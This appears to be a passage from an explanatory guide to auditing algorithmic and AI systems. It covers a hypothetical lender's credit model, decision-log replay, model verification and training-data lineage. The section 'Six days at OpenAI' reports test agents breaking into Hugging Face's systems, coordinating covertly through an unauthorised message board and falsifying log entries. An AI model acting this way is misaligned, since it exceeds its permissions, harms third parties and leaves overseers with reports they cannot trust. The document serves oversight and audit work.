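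There is a little evidence on two of these. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that had only an API, the interface through which customers send a model queries, did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, this comparison can't show which made the difference.

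### Why companies resist, and what they offer instead

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used even ordinary API access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, copy its abilities into a rival model and get around its safeguards. The lender has similar worries. Its training file holds the financial histories of up to 200,000 people who never agreed to an audit. A competitor could copy the lender's trees, and a dishonest broker could use them to coach applicants on which answers clear the cut-off.

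Inspection on the company's premises deals with much of this. The auditor works on the lender's computer and leaves with results but no loan files, but the lender controls the machine and can see what the auditor looks at. AI companies are negotiating similar terms for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that such evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

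Companies may also want control over the report. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although Anthropic's chief executive had called for publication "without editorial control" and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators state that it has made large cuts. Permission to state this is worth insisting on, because one of Reuters' sources said that the information companies consider secret can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

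Another remedy is to give the most sensitive material only to a regulator. The EU Court's 2025 ruling on credit checks takes a similar approach to trade secrets. The lender's auditor could publish the conclusions and put details of the trees in an annex for the supervisor. This protects the secret, but the annex is useful only if the supervisor has staff who can understand it, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that regulators need to invest in those skills. In the United States, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" for frontier AI companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

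### What the auditor can sign

Assurance standards distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion directly. The confidence is high but not absolute. An opinion on the lender's first criterion, which concerns replaying refusals from the log, might read:

> In our opinion, the lender met criterion 1 in all material respects for refusal letters sent last year. We drew 299 letters at random from the mailing company's records and replayed each decision, and every score matched.

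"Material" means important enough to affect what a reader would decide. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything suggested a problem:

> We interviewed credit staff, read the logging procedure and replayed 20 refusals chosen at random. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender failed to meet criterion 1 in any material respect.

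A hurried reader could miss the difference between these. If one refusal in 20 would fail the replay, a random sample of 20 would contain no failures about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20). The sample of 299 would almost certainly contain at least one.

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps the auditor from getting evidence. If it affects only part of the subject, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which excludes that part. Suppose the bureau's contract bars outsiders from seeing the loans it supplied:

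> In our opinion, the lender met criterion 2 in all material respects, except for the 60,000 loans from the credit bureau. We could not examine those loans, so we do not know whether they meet the criterion.

If nobody kept records of how staff converted the acquired lender's 20,000 loans, the auditor should report a failure to meet criterion 2, which requires the lender to account for every change to the data. This differs from a refusal of access because there are no records to hand over.

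When a limitation removes the basis for any conclusion, the auditor should decline to give one. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion. For the third criterion, on the reasons given in refusal letters, it might read:

> We do not express an opinion on criterion 3. The lender did not allow us to run its model, so we could not test whether the stated reasons lowered the applicants' scores.

A lender that expects bad results has an incentive to withhold access and accept a disclaimer, which does not mean that the lender failed. If the auditor ran the model and found wrong reasons throughout, it would issue an adverse opinion, which is more damaging. The contract can weaken the incentive to withhold access by requiring the auditor to state in the report what the lender refused. Financial auditors are normally expected to turn down work if they know in advance that management's restrictions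 will force a disclaimer.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

When the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch state's external auditor, was preparing *Understanding algorithms* (2021), ministries gave it all the information it requested and made time for interviews. It then tested nine algorithms in use. According to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), three met all the basic requirements, and the other six exposed the government to risks that included bias, data leaks and poor control over the algorithms' performance.

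One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicted where and when incidents were likely. The Court found that the police did too little to check the model for bias. The responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that according to the Court, it could not conclude whether the selection criteria had been discriminatory without looking deeper into the algorithm. The audit therefore reached a clear finding about the police's controls but none about discrimination itself.

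The digitisation minister promised immediate action, and the justice minister asked the police to tighten how they recorded bias checks. But the justice minister later objected, in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, that the Court had mostly tested the police system against the GDPR, when a separate law governs police data. The minister added that nobody could predict whether testing against that law would have led to a different result. Agreeing the audit criteria beforehand might have avoided this dispute.

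Later evidence suggests that the weaknesses went well beyond nine systems. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were listed in the public algorithm register. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in February that justice ministry inspectors had criticised error-ridden algorithms that the probation service used in some 44,000 cases a year.

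The police have since dropped the Crime Anticipation System. *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026) discusses a newspaper report that the police dropped it quietly, which makes it hard to credit the audit with the change. The Netherlands Court of Audit has since examined another police algorithm, iTrechter. In answers to parliament, the Court said that the police could give objective grounds for the characteristics used in the profiles it examined. This reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but the Court found no equivalent protection against indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage.

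### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and answered seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's planned fixes.

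OpenAI gave the researchers about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and computing credits. The researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of the credits and also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model, so they could study what it had done but not test what it would have done under other conditions.

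Under those terms, they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased model.

The researchers' access improved during the work, and so did their findings. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196, some of them duplicates, using a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. The lender's auditor uses the same logic when sampling refusal letters instead of log entries.

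Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the researchers relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that these agents made errors and might have misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers negotiated wording to mark the cuts and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts they noted. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the report gives almost no information about where the tendency came from, though it describes in detail what the agents did.

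## Tracing a decision to its inputs and model version

If the lender opens its logs and lets the auditor run its model, the auditor can test the first criterion, which is that any refusal can be traced to its records and replayed to give the same score. Rerunning a model made of decision trees is easy, and most failures come from problems with the records. A language model may not give the same output twice, even with perfect records.

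### One refusal, from letter to score

Suppose the auditor's random sample includes a refusal letter from 14 March, and its application number leads to a log entry with a score of 583.27 against a cut-off of 600.

Next, the auditor recovers the inputs as they stood on 14 March. The applicant may have paid off a debt in April, so the auditor can't rely on today's customer database. The lender needs either a copy of the data from that day or a database that keeps old values with their dates. It also needs the version of its preprocessing code used for the decision, since that code turns raw data into the model's input values. For example, the code might turn a list of payment dates into "two missed payments in the past year".

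The auditor then computes the hash of the model file the lender supplies and compares it with the hash in the log entry. If the hashes match, the auditor runs the file on the inputs, compares the score with the logged one, applies the cut-off and checks the outcome against the letter. The check against the letter is easy to skip, but a loan officer may have overruled the model, in which case the score and the letter will disagree even though the log is accurate.

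A replay can reproduce a decision without revealing that an input was wrong. Suppose the preprocessing code read a blank income field as zero. A replay from the logged values would match because the log would hold the zero, and a replay from the raw data would match because the same code would repeat the error. To catch it, someone has to check the application form. A matching score also doesn't explain why the application was refused, which takes separate tests.

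### What each log entry needs

The standards for AI logging are still drafts, so the auditor and the lender have to agree on the fields themselves. For this lender, a workable list would be:

| Field | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Application number | Matching the entry to a letter or payment |
| Time of the decision | Finding the credit file and model in use at that moment |
| Raw inputs, each with its source and date | Checking that the data existed then and came from where the lender says |
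| Input values after preprocessing | Telling whether a mismatch arose before the model or inside it |
| Preprocessing version | Repeating the conversion from raw data |
| Hash of the model file | Finding the exact model to run |
| Software version and settings | Running the model under the same conditions |
| Score | Comparing with the replay |
| Cut-off in force | Checking that the score meant refusal |
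| Human override, with name, time and reason | Accounting for a letter that disagrees with the score |

Few systems in the research literature would pass a similar test. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of AI agents that trade, checking for five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: dated inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three.

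The lender also has to keep the files that the fields point to and organize them so that someone can find them. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor worked from 44 records of automated trading-strategy development. When the files were in order of workflow stage, with links between them, it found all the evidence it was asked for and replayed all 44 decisions. With the same files in no particular order, it found 43.2% of the evidence and replayed none of the decisions. The model could make only a limited number of lookups, so a person who kept searching might have done better, although real audits also have limited time and money.

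A log field can also contain a wrong value. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed repeated runs of AI agents on financial tasks. For some models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a language model's output least random, but the software had never sent that setting, so those models ran at the provider's default. The lender's log should therefore record the cut-off the system applied, not the one in the policy manual.

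### From the log to the letters, and back

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this distinction to AI logs and recommends testing both properties against an independent record. Checking log entries against that record tests occurrence, and checking the record's entries against the log tests completeness.

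To test occurrence, the lender's auditor draws entries from the log and looks for the letter or payment that each should have produced. To test completeness, the auditor starts from letters and payments and looks for their log entries. The auditor needs offer letters as well as payments to cover all the approvals, because some approved applicants never take the loan.

Suppose outside records show 15,400 refusals, 21,900 loans paid out and 2,700 offers that applicants did not take up, for a total of 40,000 decisions. If the log has 39,940 entries, at least 60 are missing. But a log with 40,000 entries could lack 60 decisions and list 60 others twice. The auditor therefore has to match application numbers as well as totals.

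Companies often offer a hash chain as proof that a log is sound. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a later change to an entry breaks the links that follow. The chain cannot detect events that were never logged. In an invented case that Zhao uses for teaching, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

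Log entries can disappear without anyone acting dishonestly. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether AI agents may take certain actions and saves each decision before returning it. Shaw crashed the service, froze it and cut its network connections in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned had a record. Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Over five runs, crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every hash chain still passed its check.

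The stricter design had the opposite problem, recording 287 decisions that clients never received and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so the counts are weak evidence about other systems, but an auditor should expect to find both kinds of error. The lender's log could list a refusal whose letter was never sent, and an auditor would discover this only by starting from the log entry and looking for the matching letter.

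If a log entry is missing, the lender fails the first criterion because it cannot produce the record, but the auditor can't conclude that the refusal was wrong. Zhao recommends reporting the missing record as a separate finding and the decision itself as undecidable.

### How much a clean sample supports

An ordinary computer could rerun the model on all 40,000 sets of logged inputs in minutes, and the auditor should do this if the lender allows it. Finding old credit files, reading application forms and matching letters is slow, so the auditor needs to use a sample for those tasks.

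The calculation behind the sample of 299 refusals works for other sample sizes too. If *p* is the share of all decisions that would fail the full trace, *n* random decisions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is just under 5% after 59 replays without a failure and just under 1% after 299. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. For 40,000 decisions, a 1% bound still allows 400 failures. Lowering that limit to 40 would take about 3,000 replays without a failure.

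A single mismatch raises the bound by more than half, because the auditor must also include the chance of exactly one mismatch, which gives (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05.

| Random replays | Upper bound with no mismatch | Upper bound with one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0%, or about 2,000 decisions | 7.8%, or about 3,100 decisions |
| 299 | 1.0%, or about 400 decisions | 1.6%, or about 630 decisions |

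To support "at most 1%" despite one mismatch, the auditor would need to plan for 473 replays from the start. Starting with 299 and adding 174 more only if one fails would raise the probability that a log with a 1% failure rate passes from 5% to about 7.6%, because the log could pass at either stage.

The bound applies only to the group from which the auditor drew the sample. A clean sample of 299 refusal letters supports a claim about the 15,400 refusals but not about the approvals. Random sampling is also poor at finding clustered faults. The lender makes about 110 decisions a day, and if the log failed completely for one day, a random sample of 299 from the whole year would miss that day about 44% of the time. The auditor should therefore also check some decisions from the days around each model change or system failure, but exclude them from the calculation of the bound because they were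 not chosen at random.

### Where the trace breaks

The pattern of mismatches often points to the cause. If the lender overwrites customer data, replays will fail more often for older decisions, because more of the values have changed since. Update dates also help, because an input last updated in April can't be what the model read on 14 March.

A related fault occurs when the lender doesn't save the model's inputs and recomputes them later for the log. The applicant's entry might then show three missed payments, one of which fell due after the refusal. If the lender has since changed its preprocessing code, the mismatches may all be in the same direction, for example if the new code counts overtime as income and the old code did not.

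Changes at a vendor are harder to see. If the credit bureau revises the formula behind its score, the lender's own model file and hash stay the same, and replaying the logged inputs still reproduces the original decision. The likely sign is a jump in the bureau's scores on one date without a corresponding change in the lender's records. The problem is worse when a vendor hosts the whole model. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update hosted models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running.

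An edited log may show gaps in its numbering or modification times later than the decisions, but a careful editor can avoid both. The auditor should ask who can change entries. If the credit team can, the auditor should treat the log as the team's own account. US rules for securities brokers offer a model, which Ren and colleagues describe as requiring brokers to keep electronic records either on storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can recreate an altered or deleted original. A hash chain can serve a similar purpose if an outside party holds a recent hash. Otherwise, the lender could edit an entry and rebuild the whole chain.

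Records can be edited without malice. In the records Khatchadourian analysed, the test software had rewritten the logs of the cases a reviewer would most want to read, those in which the agent's decision varied, and had replaced the results of the agent's lookups with empty lists.

### Confirming the model in use

A firm could show an auditor a different model from the one it uses. The auditor cannot rule this out by rerunning the logged inputs and getting the logged outputs, because the firm supplies both the log and the model file.

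One safeguard is for the lender to send a hash of the model file to the auditor or another outside party whenever it puts a new version into use. If the file it later supplies matches the hash, the file hasn't changed since that day, but the match doesn't show that the lender used it to score anyone. The auditor also needs to know that the list of versions is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggest checking a company's model inventory against its training logs and deployment systems before drawing a sample.

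The auditor, not the lender, should draw the sample, and only after the lender has handed over the hashes and a copy of the log. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying model training, uses the same order so that the provider cannot know which parts the auditor will check.

The strongest of these safeguards is to replay live decisions. The auditor could sit in the lender's operations room, capture the inputs and scores of the next 50 applications as they arrive, and run the inputs through the file whose hash the lender has already lodged to see whether the scores match. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. The provider publishes a hash of its model, and the auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer would, identifying themselves only after the response arrives. These tests provide good evidence for the days they are run, but the auditor still depends on the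 old hashes and logs for decisions made in March.

Cryptography can link a model to a decision more directly. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit in which a financial institution proves that its credit-risk scores came from the declared neural network, without revealing the network's parameters. The auditor must still check that the inputs were genuine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) instead uses a protected part of a processor, which signs a record of the model it loaded, the grant application it read and the output it produced. A rejected applicant could later use this record to check that the evaluated file was the one they submitted.

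### When the same input gives a different answer

Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and recommends approval or refusal. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely candidates. Fixing the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices, removes much of the variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, also removes much of it.

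Neither guarantees an exact repeat. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation from Thinking Machines, an AI company, that servers process requests in batches and the batch size changes with the number of other people using the service. The lender's log is unlikely to include those other people's requests.

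Engineers can remove much of this variation if they control the machines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of addition in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. In seven test calculations, three types of Nvidia chip gave bit-for-bit identical results. With the previous best method, none of the seven gave identical results on all three chips. *EigenAI* (2026) goes further and fixes the software package, driver version, chip type and seed for each request. A lender that rents its model from a vendor usually cannot control any of these settings.

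When a log omits small details, the resulting differences in output can look like hardware problems. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt. When tests ran past midnight, the date alone caused outputs to differ between chips on up to 37.6% of prompts. An auditor replaying a March decision in December would have the same problem unless the log included the full text the model received.

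The log also needs the text of any document the model retrieved, such as the lender's policy on self-employed applicants, and the question and answer for each tool call, such as a query to the credit bureau, because documents and tools can change. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every response from a model or tool under a hash of the request, then uses the saved responses during a replay instead of making new calls. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), such a replay is valid only if the log has captured every outside response that affected the system and the code checks that each request matches the original. The replay can show whether the lender's software would turn those responses into a refusal, but not whether the model would give them again. *NovaFabric* (2026) calls rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later "a new experiment".

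To test the model itself, the auditor can compare the provider's output with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, allowing for some mismatches. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the auditor feeds the output through the copy with the same seed and checks whether the copy would have chosen each token. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The auditor sets the tolerance from honest runs on different hardware and flags any output that exceeds it. The method reliably detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text.

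With a wider tolerance, the audit misses more faults. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different chips, their standard score could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in one of the three models. Matching the auditor's hardware to the provider's solved this, as did combining the scores differently. If the provider also saves a compressed record of the model's internal activity, the auditor may need only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. Without a shared seed, the auditor can use the probability that the trusted copy assigns to the output, but detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as much text.

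The evidence is weaker if the vendor reveals only text. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method for detecting providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model. The method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *CertClaim* (2026) found that earlier tests either flagged honest providers that had made permitted changes or missed models derived from the advertised one. The lender's auditor should treat a positive result as a reason to question the vendor, not as proof of a substitution.

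The auditor and the lender must also agree on what has to match. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 runs of AI agents on two financial tasks. In one setup, the agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. When it was given a trade with a negative price, it quarantined the record all three times but called the tool that alerts a human only once. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference.

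The number of reruns also matters, because a few may not reveal that a model's answers vary. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only about 43% of the time. The criterion should therefore fix the number of reruns and the minimum share that must match the recorded decision. If the model approves the refused applicant in three reruns out of ten, the auditor should report that the refusal depended partly on chance, even if the log is flawless.

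## Tracing a model to its training data through records

The log entry for the March refusal identifies the model version, so the auditor can now trace that version to the loans used to train it, mostly by matching and counting records. Under the second criterion, the lender has to account for every row in the training file.

### Lineage graphs and their formats

A lineage graph is a diagram of how data moved and what people or programs made from it. In the lender's graph, three sources lead to three raw files: an export from its own database, the credit bureau's delivery and a copy of the acquired lender's loan table. Preparation steps turn these into one training file, and a training run turns that file into a model version. The auditor starts at the model version and follows the graph back to the sources.

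PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a common vocabulary for such graphs. Files and models are "entities", steps are "activities", and the people or organisations responsible are "agents". The lender could record that a merging step used the three raw files and generated the training file, and that a named analyst ran it. PROV doesn't specify how detailed a graph must be, so one with a single step called "data preparation" would be valid but almost useless.

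OpenLineage is an open standard for recording lineage while data software runs. The software sends messages when a job starts and finishes, listing the job's inputs and outputs. The messages can also include row counts and show which input columns fed each output column. But OpenLineage covers only software that someone has connected to it. If an analyst opened the acquired lender's table in a spreadsheet and deleted 300 rows, no message would record the deletion.

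People write datasheets to document datasets for other people to read. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual headings as motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet can explain why the lender dropped certain loans, which the other formats rarely do. Its accuracy depends on the author's memory and honesty.

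A bill of materials lists a product's components. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes how two software formats for such lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now extend to AI. The paper notes that such formats assume the licence information exists and is reliable.

| Format | What it captures | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Files, steps, the people responsible and the links between them | Any detail the author chose not to record |
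| OpenLineage | Job runs with their inputs and outputs, sometimes with row counts | Manual work and unconnected software |
| Datasheet | Purpose, collection methods and reasons for choices | The exact code and files behind each step |
| AI bill of materials | Datasets, models, versions and licences | What happened to individual rows |

All four usually describe whole files or datasets, so a graph can correctly link the training file to its three sources even if thousands of the file's rows do not belong there. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines for model providers have the same weakness. Their 14 steps on data provenance include verifying that lineage documents exist, that records capture every transformation and that version control links datasets to models, but not tracing rows or reconciling counts.

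### Tracing rows in both directions

As with the decision log, the auditor has to trace training rows back to their sources to test whether the loans are real, and trace source rows forward to the training data to test whether any are missing.

Suppose the auditor samples a row that shows a €6,500 loan ending in default. The auditor uses the loan number to find the original record in the bureau's delivery, which shows the borrower 95 days behind on payments. The lender counts anything over 90 days as a default, and when the auditor runs the preparation code on the raw record, it produces the same row. The auditor then checks the raw file against the bureau's delivery note and reads the contract behind it. The contract may allow the lender to use the data only to compare its default rates with those of other lenders, in which case the lender would have no right to train on the row even though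 its origin is fully documented.

This trace requires an identifier in every row. Lenders often remove loan numbers from training files to protect borrowers' privacy, so the auditor must match rows by amount and date, which several loans may share. Lenders could protect borrowers and keep the rows traceable by replacing each loan number with a code and storing the key separately.

The auditor should sample each source separately. A random sample of 299 rows from the whole file would include only about 30 of the acquired lender's loans. Even if all 30 were traced successfully, the failure rate in that source, which has the weakest records, could still be nearly 10%.

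For the forward trace, the auditor starts from a record that wasn't created for training, such as the lender's loan ledger. Each sampled loan should lead either to a row in the training file or to a documented reason for leaving it out. Starting from the export would miss any loan that never reached it. The ledger itself omits people the lender refused, because they never had loans. The model learned nothing about how they would have repaid, and tracing rows can't show what it would have learned from them.

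### 1,700 rows too many

The lender says it trained the model on 200,000 loans, but that is the number it collected. Its preparation document lists 12,600 exclusions, so the training file should hold 187,400 rows. The auditor counts 189,100, which is 1,700 too many.

There are several possible explanations, and each would leave different signs:

| What may have happened | What the auditor would find |
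|---|---|
| An exclusion step failed or ran after someone had saved the file | Rows that meet a documented exclusion rule |
| A step that joined two tables copied some loans | The same loan number in several rows |
| Staff excluded 1,700 loans for two reasons each and counted them twice | The same loan numbers under two exclusion rules, and no wrongly kept rows |
| Someone added a late delivery | Loan numbers that are in none of the three raw files |
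| Staff added artificial loans to give the model more examples of default | Rows with no source record at all |

If staff counted some exclusions twice, the file is right and the document is wrong. The other explanations affect what the model learned.

The auditor's first question should be whether this is the right file. If its hash differs from the one in the record of the training run, the lender may have handed over an earlier draft. If the hashes match, the auditor asks for the row count before and after every step, and breaks the total down by source:

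| Source | Collected | Documented exclusions | Expected | Found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own loans | 120,000 | 3,900 | 116,100 | 116,100 | 0 |
| Credit bureau | 60,000 | 6,600 | 53,400 | 53,000 | −400 |
| Acquired lender | 20,000 | 2,100 | 17,900 | 20,000 | +2,100 |
| Total | 200,000 | 12,600 | 187,400 | 189,100 | +1,700 |

So the file has 2,100 extra loans from the acquired lender and is missing 400 from the bureau, and these errors partly cancel out in the total. As with the decision log, the auditor should match individual loan numbers as well as totals.

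All 20,000 of the acquired lender's loans are still in the file, which suggests the exclusion step never worked on them. The auditor asks for the code and finds that it searches for loan numbers in the acquiring lender's format, which the acquired company did not use. The preparation document listed the exclusions staff had planned, and nobody checked them against the resulting file.

Next, the auditor asks why the lender wanted to exclude these 2,100 loans. Suppose they were still being repaid, so they had no final outcome. If the code treated a blank outcome as a default, the model learned from 2,100 defaults that may never have happened, and it may have become too strict with similar applicants. The auditor also needs a separate explanation for the 400 missing bureau loans. If most of them were defaults, leaving them out would tend to make the model more lenient.

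A backward trace alone could have missed all this. Each of the 2,100 rows leads to a real loan on file, so it would pass unless the auditor also checked it against the exclusion rules. The lender fails the second criterion because it can't account for its exclusions, but this doesn't establish whether the errors changed the March refusal.

### One fingerprint for a whole dataset

The auditor also needs to know that the files are the ones the lender used at the time. A hash can show this for one file. For a large set of files or rows, engineers often use a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

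Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, describe the usual method. The software hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the Merkle root. For four files A, B, C and D, where + means writing one hash after the other:

- AB = hash(hash(A) + hash(B))
- CD = hash(hash(C) + hash(D))
- root = hash(AB + CD)

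If someone alters one digit in file C, its hash changes, and so do CD and the root. The lender can also prove that C belongs to the set without showing the other files. It gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash AB, and the auditor recomputes the root. If each of 189,100 loans is hashed separately, each proof needs only 18 hashes. The bureau might accept this, because the auditor could check sampled loans without seeing the others.

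A mismatched root doesn't prove tampering, because saving the same table with its dates in another format also changes the root. A match can also hide an error, because Xu and colleagues' method repeats the last hash when a level of the tree has an odd number of them. In a file of 189,100 rows, for example, repeating the last four rows would leave the root unchanged. The lender should therefore record the row count next to the root.

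Like the log's hash chain, a root is useful only once someone outside the lender holds a copy. The bureau could help by signing each delivery. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) explain in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that digital signatures show who data came from and whether it changed on the way. They also explain that any edit to a signed photograph, even cropping, breaks the camera's signature. The editing software then has to sign the new version, so the viewer has to trust that software. The same problem would arise when the lender converts the bureau's signed delivery into training rows. Balan and colleagues found that this preparation stage was still not fully verifiable in AI pipelines in 2025.

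Even an unbroken set of hashes can't show whether the data was accurate or complete when someone recorded it. If the file confused one borrower with another or left out loan defaults from the start, its root hash would still match at every check.

A hash also cannot show that the data was lawful. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books, came from a pirate library but circulated under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse material freely. Every copy could have matched its published hash and still been pirated. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In a case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. More elaborate schemes have the same limit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*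 (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a Merkle tree to tie a dataset's sources, preparation steps and licences to one record, but that record could not show whether a licence was false.

### What audits of public datasets found

Few outsiders can check a lender's files, but anyone can check published datasets. Researchers have mostly examined these datasets' licences, partly because they can compare the licence on a download page with the one the original creators gave.

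In the best-known audit, from 2023, Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections that developers used to fine-tune language models (train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). Annotators looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creators had chosen, often a more permissive one. The annotators cut the unspecified share from over 72% to 30%, so the licence information for many datasets existed but was missing from the download page.

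The same initiative later studied other media. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) found that fewer than 33% of datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets had restrictions on commercial use. A company that checked only a dataset's own licence would often miss the restrictions on the content inside it.

Audits from 2026 follow the data further, into models and the applications built on them. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues found that 96.5% of the datasets they examined, all labelled with common permissive licences, lacked the licence text that those licences require. This is less serious than a wrong licence, since the dataset creators may well have meant to allow reuse. More important for lineage, when the researchers tried to match the 12,514 different dataset names listed as training data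 for models to actual datasets, they could match only 10,193, leaving nearly a fifth unidentified.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. In the chains where every item had one, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but every type of stricter licence survived less than 7% of the time. Developers usually replaced the stricter licence with a permissive one.

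One popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains, so the 62.3% doesn't mean that most datasets lack a licence. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data never had. The study covers only models that declare their training data, and nobody knows whether the others are better or worse. The audits counted different things, so they can't show whether records have improved since 2023. But they all found that information gets lost when data passes from one holder to the next, which is where the lender's records failed.

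### Bought data and borrowed models

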